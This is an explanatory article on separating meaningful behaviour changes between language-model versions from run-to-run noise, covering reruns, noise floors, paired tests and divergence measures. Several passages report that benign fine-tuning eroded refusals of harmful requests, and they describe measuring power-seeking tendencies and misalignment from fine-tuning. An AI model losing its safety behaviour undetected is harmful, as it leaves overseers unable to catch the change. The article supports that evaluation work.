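# Telling meaningful changes in a language model's behaviour from harmless variation

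## Why two versions of a model differ even when nothing important changed

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers often train a model further for a particular job, fix a fault, compress it to make it cheaper to run, or replace it with a newer release. After each change, someone has to check whether the model still behaves as it did, usually by giving the old and new versions the same test and comparing their scores. But scores also vary when the model hasn't changed, and an evaluator who ignores this variation will eventually report an improvement or a fault that isn't there.

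In an invented example, a company uses a model to answer multiple-choice questions about medicines. The model scores 70.0% on a test of 1,000 questions. The company trains it further on pharmacy textbooks, and the new version scores 71.2%. Then an engineer reruns the old version on the same questions with the same settings, and it scores 70.9%, so three quarters of the apparent gain appears without any change to the model.

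### What a version consists of

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved during or after training. The company fine-tuned its model, which Google's machine learning glossary defines as giving a second, task-specific training pass to a model that has already had its general training. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. Developers can also quantise a model, which means storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time.

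The serving stack is everything that turns a model's weights into outputs: the inference engine (the program that runs the model, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp), the hardware, the kernels (small routines that carry out single operations on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices), the way the server groups incoming requests, and the settings for choosing words. Because these parts vary, two companies can serve identical weights and get different answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore treats a model and everything about how it runs as one unit, including whether it reasons step by step before answering. In a comparison, the baseline model is the accepted version, and the candidate model is the changed version under test.

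The settings for choosing words need a closer look, because they contain the one source of randomness that developers put there on purpose. Text comes out in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose that after "take this tablet with" the model gives "food" a probability of 60%, "water" 30% and "milk" 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2%. The software then picks a token at random using these probabilities, so one run may continue with "food" and another with "water". As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it makes the choice non-random.

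Even greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, often gives different text for the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different score. That is enough to reverse a near tie between two tokens, and once one token changes, the rest of the answer may differ too. In its 2026 guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero and asks evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings of every run.

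### Three questions that evaluators confuse

A manager at the company who sees scores of 70.0% and 71.2% might ask whether the model has changed. This could mean whether the two versions differ at all, whether they differ by more than harmless variation, or whether the difference matters. A question-by-question count for the invented case helps to distinguish these meanings. A flip is a question on which two runs give different answers, whether or not either answer is correct.

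| Compared with the first run of the baseline | Fine-tune | Baseline, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right now | 62 | 57 |
| Right before, wrong now | 50 | 48 |
| Wrong both times, with different answers | 28 | 27 |
| Total flips | 140 | 132 |
| Change in score, in percentage points | +1.2 | +0.9 |

The two versions have different weights, and 140 answers flipped between them. But 132 answers also flipped in the rerun, so finding a difference shows little about whether anything important changed. Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar (2025) make the same point about single outputs in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. Comparing two outputs isn't enough, because they may differ by chance alone.

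To tell whether the 1.2-point change is harmless variation, the company needs something to compare it with. The reference variation is the set of differences caused by changes the evaluator has decided in advance to treat as harmless, such as a rerun or a restart. Its measured size on a given test is the noise floor. The fine-tune moved the score by 1.2 points and a rerun moved it by 0.9, so the company can't tell from the table whether the fine-tune had more effect than an ordinary rerun.

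Whether the difference matters depends on what the company does with the model. Suppose it repeats the test with 100,000 questions, the gap stays at 1.2 points, and reruns now differ by about a tenth of a point. The gap is almost certainly real, but it doesn't matter to a company that would need a three-point gain to justify the cost of switching. But if the 50 lost questions include every question on children's doses, and reruns of the baseline keep getting those right, the company has a serious problem even though its average went up. Much published work establishes one of these things, such as that a difference is real, and leaves the reader to infer another, such as that it matters. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, notes that methods for detecting a shift in a model's outputs show that something changed, but not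 whether the outputs got worse.

### The statistics, on the same numbers

Both versions answered the same 1,000 questions, so the company can make a *paired comparison*, question by question, rather than comparing only the averages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's paper may have been easier. If both sat the same paper, the ten-point gap is better evidence that the second pupil is stronger. In the invented case, the questions that both versions got right or both got wrong drop out of the comparison, leaving the 62 gains and 50 losses.

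The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no real difference. Here it means the fine-tune is neither better nor worse than the baseline, so each of the 112 questions whose marking changed was as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. For a split of 62 to 50 it is about 0.3, so two equally good versions would produce a split at least that lopsided about 30% of the time. Because the calculation assumes that the fine-tune made no difference, 0.3 is not the probability that this assumption is true.

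Evaluators conventionally declare a change when the p-value falls below 0.05. At this threshold, about one in every twenty tests of an unchanged model will produce a *false alarm*, in which the evaluator declares a change that isn't real. With 1,000 questions and this many changed marks, the evaluator would declare a change at a gap of roughly 2.1 points in either direction.

A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true difference that fit the data. The 95% interval here runs from about −0.9 to +3.3 points, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100. If the company had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as results from separate exams, the interval would have been nearly twice as wide, from −2.8 to +5.2.

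*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. If the fine-tune truly is 1.2 points better, a test like this one would detect the improvement only about one time in five. Kaplan's paper on disposition drift gives the rule that the smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap. The company's standard error is just under 1.1 points, so its test can reliably detect changes of about 3 points or more. Detecting a 1.2-point change as reliably would take about 6,000 questions.

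Low power is why failing to find a difference proves so little. As Kaplan puts it in the paper on inference optimisations, "Not significantly different from zero" is not "equivalent". To conclude that a candidate is effectively unchanged, an evaluator must set a tolerance before the test, which is the largest acceptable difference, and then show that the true difference lies within it. With a tolerance of two points, the company could not show this either, because its interval reaches 3.3.

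### Comparing a model with itself

The engineer's rerun was a small A/A comparison. The name comes from websites, where companies test a new page by showing version A to half their visitors and version B to the rest. In an A/A test, both halves see the same page. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, describe using A/A tests to measure how much results vary when the versions are identical and to check the test itself. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag a difference in about 5% of A/A comparisons. If it flags one in 30% of them, something the statistical formula left out is moving the scores.

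The evaluator runs the baseline language model twice and treats the second run as if it were a candidate. Kaplan compares this to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading twice for the same object before trusting it. The two runs are interchangeable, so the expected difference between them is exactly zero, and any difference that appears is noise. This holds even when the grader is biased, because a harsh grader is equally harsh to both runs.

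That makes the A/A result the natural standard for judging a candidate's gap. Both are measured in the same units, with the same questions and grader. The A/A result also reflects every disturbance present during the runs, while a standard error formula covers only the sources of variation it models. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) calls variation under identical prompts "baseline behavioural drift" and argues that without measuring it, one cannot tell whether an intervention had an effect or the difference was noise.

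A single rerun is not enough to judge the gain by, however, because its score depends partly on chance. The engineer's rerun scored 70.9%, but it might have scored 70.1%, and the fine-tune's 1.2-point gain would then have looked much more impressive. Suppose the company runs the baseline twenty times and the scores range from 68.9% to 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The gap between two such runs then has a standard deviation of about 1 point (0.7 multiplied by the square root of 2). The manager can therefore expect two runs of the unchanged model to differ by at least as much as the fine-tune's gain about a quarter of the time.

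A noise floor includes only the variation present when the evaluator measured it. Twenty reruns on one server don't measure variation from restarts. They also use the same 1,000 questions each time, so they measure what Wang calls *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, but not *data noise*, which comes from having drawn these questions instead of another equally good set. A company can ignore data noise if it cares only about these particular questions, but not if it wants to know how well the model understands medicines. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores across languages, therefore uses its noise floor to judge how big a gap is and a separate statistical test to decide whether the gap is real.

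### Where the variation comes from

Comparisons of two builds usually change more than the evaluator intended. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, point out that someone who tests a quantised model against its original has often also switched engines, has certainly started a new server, and may have altered the batching and the kernels. They keep two kinds of flip apart. Those that follow from a deliberate change are the price of that change, whereas flips between identically configured servers are a defect to repair. In the order in which they arise, the sources are these:

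- Retraining seed: the random number that fixes the initial values and the order of the data in a training run.
- Checkpoint: the training step at which developers happened to save the weights.
- Number format: the precision in which a provider stores and computes the weights, which it may not disclose.
- Hardware: the type and number of chips.
- Inference engine: *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) treats this choice as a setting in its own right, one that alters token probabilities before any sampling begins.
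- Kernel: the routine for each operation, which some libraries select according to the packages they find installed.
- Server instance: a restart with identical settings can still lead to different arithmetic.
- Test questions: the particular sample the evaluator drew.
- Prompt: the wording and layout of each question.
- Batch: the other requests that the server processes at the same moment.
- Sampling seed: the random draws at any temperature above zero.
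- Environment: for a model that acts as an agent, the websites, tools and files it meets along the way.
- Answer extraction: the rule that finds the final answer in a longer text.
- Grader: a second language model, in many tests, that may mark the same answer differently on another day.

Repeating the test helps with only some of these. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates components that behave like random draws, such as the questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs, from fixed choices, such as the temperature and scoring method. Averaging over more draws shrinks the random components but not the effects of the fixed choices, which are the same in every run. If the company had tested its baseline on one engine and its fine-tune on another, fifty repeats of each would have given a very precise estimate of the combined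 effect of the engine and the fine-tuning, but would not have shown how much of the gap came from the pharmacy textbooks.

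## Choosing which variation to treat as harmless

Two evaluators can reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they treat different amounts of variation as harmless. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much an uncompressed model's scores vary over repeated runs with random sampling, and counts a quantised model as lossless for all practical purposes if it stays within this spread. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check for customers who want to know whether a provider ran the model they asked for. Customer and provider use the same sampling seed, so the check has to allow for little more than rounding noise. With that much smaller allowance, it identifies 4-bit quantisation almost without error from 300 tokens of output. An operator who cares about test scores can reasonably use the sampling spread, but it is too wide for a customer checking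 that they got the unquantised model they paid for.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025) found in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* that the same models could pass or fail depending on how much change the test allowed. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity and tested whether the toxicity of its output had shifted. When they allowed only as much change as different sampling settings produce, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models every time. When they allowed as much change as separates Llama 3 from a version tuned to refuse less, it flagged almost none. Evaluators should therefore choose the reference for allowed change, and write down their reasons, before seeing the candidate's results, so that they can't pick a reference to get the verdict they want.

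### Four conditions for a reference

A variation makes a sound reference if it meets four conditions:

1. The people responsible for the model would accept it without a new evaluation.
2. It affects the candidate as well as the baseline.
3. Separate evidence shows that it leaves the behaviour of interest acceptable.
4. The evaluator can repeat it often enough to measure its size.

One test is whether a company already accepts the variation without retesting. Suppose the company with the medicines model restarts its server every Monday and doesn't retest afterwards. If it rejected a fine-tune for differing from the baseline by no more than a restart does, it would be holding the fine-tune to a stricter standard than it applies to the baseline every week. Changes of inference engine don't belong in its reference, because the spread between engines can be large and a careful company would retest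 after a move.

An operator has to know about variation to accept it, though. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that answer by choosing from a fixed list of options. The library they used for the original versions runs some layers on one of three kernels, depending only on which packages the machine has installed, and the release they tested doesn't report which one ran. Switching between two of these kernels changed 10 of 2,400 decisions in the smaller model and 14 in the larger. An operator who never retests after installing a package doesn't know about this variation, and so hasn't accepted it.

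The reference estimates how much the candidate's score would move if nothing important had changed, so both must be subject to the same disturbances. Restarting llama.cpp changed none of the 2,400 decisions in either of Blagojevich and Sunderland's models, while restarting vLLM changed up to 22. An evaluator who judged a llama.cpp build against vLLM restarts would excuse as many as 22 changed decisions that restarting llama.cpp can't explain. Sampling settings also matter. In Kaplan's study of inference optimisations, two runs of the unmodified model at a temperature of 0.7 had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 of 40 hard problems. That result doesn't show how much a model served with greedy decoding would vary.

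Routine operations can do damage. In his study of disposition drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on a harmless-looking dataset of 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The test had only 35 harmful requests and Kaplan calls the observation exploratory, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. But if a company retrained its model every month on data like this and treated the resulting variation as harmless, the model could lose much of its safety training without anyone noticing.

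The evidence has to concern the behaviour in question. Kaplan's neutral fine-tunes showed no clear increase in seeking extra resources or access, so they are a better reference for that tendency than for refusals, although on Llama the test could not rule out a five-point shift. The evidence also has to come from the settings in which the model will run. One of Kaplan's Qwen fine-tunes, trained on data that was three-quarters harmful, stayed within three points of the neutral fine-tune on the resource-seeking questions with reasoning on, but was 30 points worse with reasoning off.

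Repeating a measurement only once gives a poor estimate of how much it varies. Blagojevich and Sunderland started three identically configured servers for a 4-bit build of their larger model. One pair of servers differed on 4 decisions, and each of the other two pairs differed on 22. If they had started only the two servers that differed least, they would have put the noise floor at less than a fifth of its largest measured value. Training runs take more compute than restarts, so researchers often do only one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of the bad behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause, used a single seed for each fine-tuning configuration, so its confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

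### Matching the reference to the change

The right variation to compare against depends on the change. For each of five common changes, the table lists the variation that best distinguishes the change from its most likely harmless explanation.

| Change under test | Reference variation | What a larger difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to the serving software | Restarts of the baseline on the same engine | The patch |
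| Quantised build | The unquantised model on the same engine, with restarts of both | Lower precision, not a change of engine |
| Fine-tune | Retraining with other seeds, and tuning on neutral data | The content of the training data |
| New checkpoint | Neighbouring checkpoints from the same run | A lasting change, not step-to-step wobble |
| Hosted model after an update | The same hosted model at other times | The update, not ordinary fluctuation |

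A change in behaviour after fine-tuning has two possible harmless explanations, so it should be compared against two references. One explanation is chance variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training recipe with only the seed changed and describes the resulting spread as what comes from "doing nothing at all". That spread was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually reported with evaluations, which doesn't measure differences between training runs.

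Part of any such spread is ordinary rerun noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied labels that record how difficult each training problem is for a model. Models trained with different seeds produced different labels, but drawing fresh answers from one fixed model reproduced about 81% of that disagreement. Rerun noise in the spread does no harm when the candidate's gap contains the same noise, but the evaluator shouldn't add it a second time or attribute the whole spread to training.

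The other innocent explanation is that any further training, whatever its content, shifts the behaviour. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) studied defences that reduce one risk in a model but increase another. For four such cases, it also tuned the original model on school mathematics problems, with the same amount of updating. In two cases, the mathematics tuning lowered the risk that the defence had raised. In the other two, it raised that risk by 10.1% and 19.9%, compared with 35.7% and 56.3% for the defences. Roughly 30% of those increases might therefore have followed from any comparable tuning, though this estimate is rough because it rests on selected cases with one control each.

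Neutral tuning matters even more when the evaluator measures a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Kaplan tracked an internal signal associated with power-seeking. Training on correct medical advice shifted the signal without making the model's answers less aligned, and harmful content added a further shift about half as large. Without the neutral fine-tune for comparison, most of the total shift would have looked like a warning sign.

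When comparing checkpoints, an evaluator can get a reference for harmless variation with little extra work. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the scores of a one-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints ranged over 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They also trained 20 models, varying the initial values in half of them and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between training runs (R² of 0.82 for initial values and 0.86 for data order). An evaluator who can't retrain a model can therefore use neighbouring checkpoints to learn which benchmarks are noisy. The two spreads may still differ in size, so one can't simply replace the other.

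Users of a hosted model can't restart or retrain it, so they can only measure harmless variation by repeating their queries. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two dated versions of an OpenAI model used as a grader that ranks items. Moving to the newer version changed 27.3% of the items in the top 30%, but a repeat with the newer version alone changed 18.2%. Users have to collect such repeats in advance, because they can't query a version once the provider withdraws it.

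### Is the choice circular?

An obvious objection is that this is circular. To call a variation harmless, the evaluator must already have made the kind of judgement the reference was supposed to support. If the company knows that restarts are harmless because a test found no important difference, that test must already have relied on some standard for which differences are important.

One reply is to judge once, by other means, whether restart variation is harmless. The company could restart its server ten times and have pharmacists check whether each answer from every run is safe to give a patient. That standard doesn't depend on any comparison between versions. The pharmacists' review is expensive, but the company can then use restarts as its reference for many cheaper comparisons. However, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the size of restart variation depends on both the model and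 the build, so a clean result for one build doesn't carry over to the next.

Another reply is to treat harmlessness as a policy choice rather than a discovery. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, propose written "kernel contracts". A contract states how far a serving program may drift from a reference program on each group of prompts, and what happens when it drifts further. The system may log the breach, send the affected prompts to a more precise kernel, or return to the reference. Because the limits are written down, outsiders can dispute them.

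A stated limit can still be badly chosen. One clause in Wu and Xu's trial contract allowed at most 15% of prompts in any group to show an average shift in token probabilities of more than about 5%. Three configurations using a common 16-bit number format met this limit over all 500 prompts, where 9.4% to 11.4% of prompts had shifts that large. Among the 62 prompts where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens, 27.4% to 33.9% did. If the policy had covered only the full set, all three configurations would have counted as harmless under that clause. A policy can also be too vague to check. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits published claims of lossless compression, notes that the quantisation paper with "statistically-lossless" in its title includes no equivalence test at a declared margin.

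Evaluators sometimes don't have to judge which differences are harmless, because theory shows that there should be none beyond chance. The simplest case is comparing a model with itself. Kaplan's study of inference optimisations adds a less trivial one, strict speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that provably preserves the full model's output probabilities. Any measured difference beyond chance must then come from a fault in the experiment, and this control exposed two faults in Kaplan's own code. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and with real rounding the full model rejected 0.7% of the proposed tokens even when it had proposed them itself.

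But proving that nothing changed doesn't prove that the baseline was acceptable. If the medicines model gives a dangerous dose once in a thousand answers, every rerun will do so at the same rate. The company needs the pharmacists for a product like that, whereas a written policy is enough where mistakes do little harm and someone will notice them.

### References that are too wide or too narrow

An evaluator whose reference is too wide will treat harmful changes as harmless. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) scored 121 fine-tunes of one open model and 92 of another for several kinds of misbehaviour. In many categories the fine-tunes were riskier on average than the model they came from, and the spread among them was larger than the average shift. An evaluator who used such a collection as the reference would pass a candidate that had become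 clearly less safe, because fine-tunes often become less safe.

Comparing a candidate only with a neutral fine-tune can also hide a meaningful change. A candidate whose refusal rate on harmful requests is 19 percentage points below the original model's would look unchanged beside Kaplan's neutral Llama fine-tune, whose rate had fallen by the same amount. Reporting the candidate's distance from both the neutral fine-tune and the original model avoids this problem. The first distance isolates the effect of the new data, and the second is the change users will experience. Kaplan measures drift mainly from the neutral fine-tune, but he also ran the unmodified model in every session as a control.

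If the reference is too narrow, the evaluator flags everything. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare a hosted model with its own past by recording the probabilities it assigns to a single token. Their test can detect one step of fine-tuning. It also detects new hardware or software, which they count as real changes because any systematic difference might affect research that depends on the model. This policy suits a researcher who has to reproduce an experiment. At the medicines company, it would raise an alarm after routine maintenance whose effects no patient could notice, and staff would soon start ignoring the alarms.

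Collecting more data fixes neither error. With a narrow reference, a larger test makes the problem worse because it detects even smaller differences that nobody cares about. With a wide reference, it makes the measurement more precise but leaves the reference just as permissive. It helps to try the reference on cases with known answers. Kaplan's study of inference optimisations included two versions that skip some of the model's layers to save computation. He had already measured how much quality they lose, so he could check that the method would detect it. A proposed reference is too wide if it treats as harmless a version that the company knows to be bad, and too narrow if it flags a restart that the pharmacists have already approved.

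### A defect to fix and a price to weigh

Restarts and quantisation both flip answers, but Blagojevich and Sunderland don't pool them as "technical noise", because the two kinds of flip call for different responses. When an identically configured server gives a different decision, nobody chose the difference and the user gains nothing from it, so an engineer should look for the cause. Quantisation is a deliberate choice to save space. A 4-bit build of the smaller model takes 5.7 gigabytes instead of 18.2, but it changes 5.8% of decisions compared with the unquantised model on the same engine. Someone has to decide whether the saving is worth those changes, which partly depends on how safe the quantised model is.

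Pooling the variation from restarts and quantisation makes both harder to judge. On Blagojevich and Sunderland's 2,400 questions, restarts changed at most 22 decisions and 4-bit quantisation changed up to 139. If an evaluator included the quantisation changes in the reference for normal variation, a server fault that changed 100 decisions would pass as normal. If the evaluator instead blamed quantisation for every changed decision, the operator might give up a worthwhile saving and still have an unreliable server.

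The word "defect" is a little too strong, because removing nondeterminism has drawbacks. Wu and Xu note that requiring bit-for-bit equality would sacrifice the speed that batching and low-precision kernels provide. The llama.cpp server that reproduced every decision handles one sequence at a time, which may be too slow for a busy service. An operator can accept restart variation for the sake of speed, but should then record it as a drawback with its own limit. It still belongs in the reference for a serving patch, since the patched version will have it too. If engineers later reduce it, the noise floor falls and the same test can detect smaller changes.

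### Prompt rewording

Researchers disagree most about whether to treat differences caused by rewording a prompt as harmless. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the best case for doing so in *Compared to What?*. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, so the swap gave no reason to think the model was especially sensitive to gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues compare choosing a baseline to choosing the control condition of an experiment, and recommend paraphrases that alter about as many tokens as the edit under study.

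Their method can overturn published findings. In data from an earlier study that had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it doesn't explain away every effect.

Rewording easily meets some of the conditions for a reference. Users phrase the same question in many ways without anyone retesting the model, and paraphrases take little effort to produce in bulk. But evidence that the resulting variation is acceptable is lacking. A medical model that changes one answer in seven because of a paraphrase has a serious fault, and an evaluator who uses that variation as the reference will treat equally large faults as harmless. Yang and colleagues measure whether a model is unusually sensitive to something, and leave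 open whether the sensitivity is appropriate. The size of the variation may also differ between versions of a model. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording than the base model it was built from.

An evaluator comparing a baseline model with a candidate has a simpler reason to leave rewording out of the reference. Both versions can be given exactly the same prompts, so rewording contributes nothing to the gap between them. Yang and colleagues couldn't do this because they were studying edits to prompts, which always change the wording. Rewording is more useful as part of the test. The evaluator can give both versions several phrasings of each question and check whether paraphrasing disrupts the candidate's answers more than the baseline's.

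## Choosing how to measure the difference between two versions

The medicines company's fine-tune scored 1.2 points above its baseline, and 140 of its 1,000 answers changed. An evaluator could also compare the probabilities the two models assign to each word, or the wording of whole answers. Each measure has its own noise floor, so the evaluator has to pick a measure before running any A/A comparison. The choice depends on the evaluator's access to the models and on which changes would matter.

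| Measure | What the evaluator needs | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | Outputs from both versions, plus an answer key or grader | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Flip rate | Both versions' answers to the same questions | Whether a change is for the better, or a shift in confidence that leaves the answer the same |
| Distance between token probabilities | The probabilities both versions give to possible next tokens in the same text | Whether a different token changes the meaning, or how changes build up over a long answer |
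| Distance between samples of outputs | Several outputs per prompt from each version | Whether the outputs got better or worse, and anything the rule for comparing texts ignores |

### Average scores and flips

The difference in average score is

difference = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − bᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, and bᵢ and cᵢ are 1 if the baseline and the candidate answer question i correctly and 0 if they don't. The flip rate is the number of questions with different answers, divided by n. Ten invented multiple-choice questions show how far apart the two measures can be:

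| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | A | D |
| Baseline | B | D | A | C | A | B | A | B | C | B |
| Candidate | B | D | A | C | C | D | D | C | B | B |

Both versions get six questions right, so the difference in score is zero. But their answers to questions 5 to 9 differ, a flip rate of 50%. The candidate lost questions 5 and 6, gained 7 and 8, and swapped one wrong answer for another on question 9. An evaluator can count these flips without knowing the correct answers, but needs them to tell the gains from the losses.

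Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, started the argument for counting flips. They compared compressed models with their 16-bit originals on seven tests. Six quantisation schemes left accuracy within about 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Their definition excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, so they would count four flips in the table above. Including wrong-to-wrong changes would have raised their multiple-choice figures by roughly 20% to 40%.

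Gains and losses can balance even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right and a right answer has several ways to become wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this through the *top margin*, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choice of answer. A small disturbance can change the model's answer when this margin is narrow, and margins tend to be narrower on questions the model gets wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the margin averaged 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that got 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, its score would fall by less than half a percentage point.

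Flip rates also depend on the test. The same 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. The noise floor for flips therefore has to be measured on the same questions as the comparison.

Whether flips matter to users is harder to show. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 80 two-part questions, and all six compressed versions of the largest Llama 2 scored below the original, by 0.2 to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. All six comparisons use the same baseline score, so one lucky run of the original would make every compressed version look worse. One compressed version of a smaller model scored 0.35 above its original, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain some of the drops. They also read the answers themselves and found more mistakes and more ignored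 instructions in those from compressed models, though they call this reading subjective and describe flips as only a warning.

### Distances between token probabilities

A candidate can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. To detect this, an evaluator compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. If the baseline gives token v the probability p(v) and the candidate gives it q(v), the two usual measures are

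total variation = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σᵥ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence has no upper limit. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. Two possible candidates show the difference, using the words that might follow "take this tablet with":

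| | "food" | "water" | "milk" | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Candidate A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 nats |
| Candidate B | 65% | 35% | 0.0001% | 0.10 | 1.06 nats |

Neither candidate produces a flip, because "food" stays on top. Both move a tenth of the probability, but candidate B almost rules out "milk", which makes its KL divergence more than 25 times as large. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids KL divergence because mismatches on very unlikely tokens can dominate it. An evaluator who worries about a model ruling out a rare but necessary warning might prefer KL because it is sensitive to such tokens.

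To measure either distance over a longer text, the evaluator feeds both versions the same text and averages the distance over its tokens. This technique, called *teacher forcing*, ensures that both versions always predict from the same preceding words. It requires token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide or provide only for the top few tokens.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most probable token changed. That share was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means roughly 3% of the model's top choices have changed. This relationship is empirical, and on code the ratio fell to about 0.91 for one of three new models.

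KL divergence is harder to convert into the share of top choices that changed. A small disturbance of size ε changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, but changes KL in proportion to ε², so the share of changed top choices grows roughly with the square root of KL. The multiplier on that square root ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 nats could correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top choices changing.

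Most of that variation comes from averaging before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in a hundred has a KL of 1 and the rest have none. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the first would have roughly ten times as many flips. When Felicio paired compressed models across different models and texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. When both measurements came from the same model and text, KL misordered only 0.2% of pairs. An evaluator comparing a candidate with reruns on one fixed text can safely use either measure, but shouldn't reuse a KL threshold from someone else's report.

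Published scales for KL need the same caution. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated KL in bits per byte of text. The estimate was about 0.1 for retraining a small model with another seed, a median of 0.40 for fine-tuning, 0.49 for 4-bit quantisation, and 2.2 for switching between unrelated types of model. Assuming about four bytes per token, 0.49 bits per byte is about 1.4 nats per token, more than ten times the median Felicio reports for simple 4-bit rounding. The two studies used different models, texts and estimation methods, so neither figure can serve as a general standard for 4-bit models.

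Token-level distances also count changes that make no difference to the answer. If a candidate moves probability from "food" to "meals", the total variation rises although the patient gets the same advice. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers never increases the distance. In one of their tests, quantising a model lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 68.7% and flipped 4.84% of its answers, while the total variation was 0.56. The total variation was measured on the next token after the prompt, over the whole vocabulary, whereas the accuracy came from comparing complete answer options, so 0.56 doesn't mean that more than half of the answers changed.

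Two versions can be the same distance from the original model but differ greatly in accuracy. Felicio compressed one model by two methods that gave the same KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same share of token flips on school mathematics problems. One method lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

### Distances between samples of whole outputs

Customers of a hosted model often see only its text. They can still compare two versions by collecting several outputs for each prompt and checking whether outputs from different versions resemble each other less than outputs from the same version do. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

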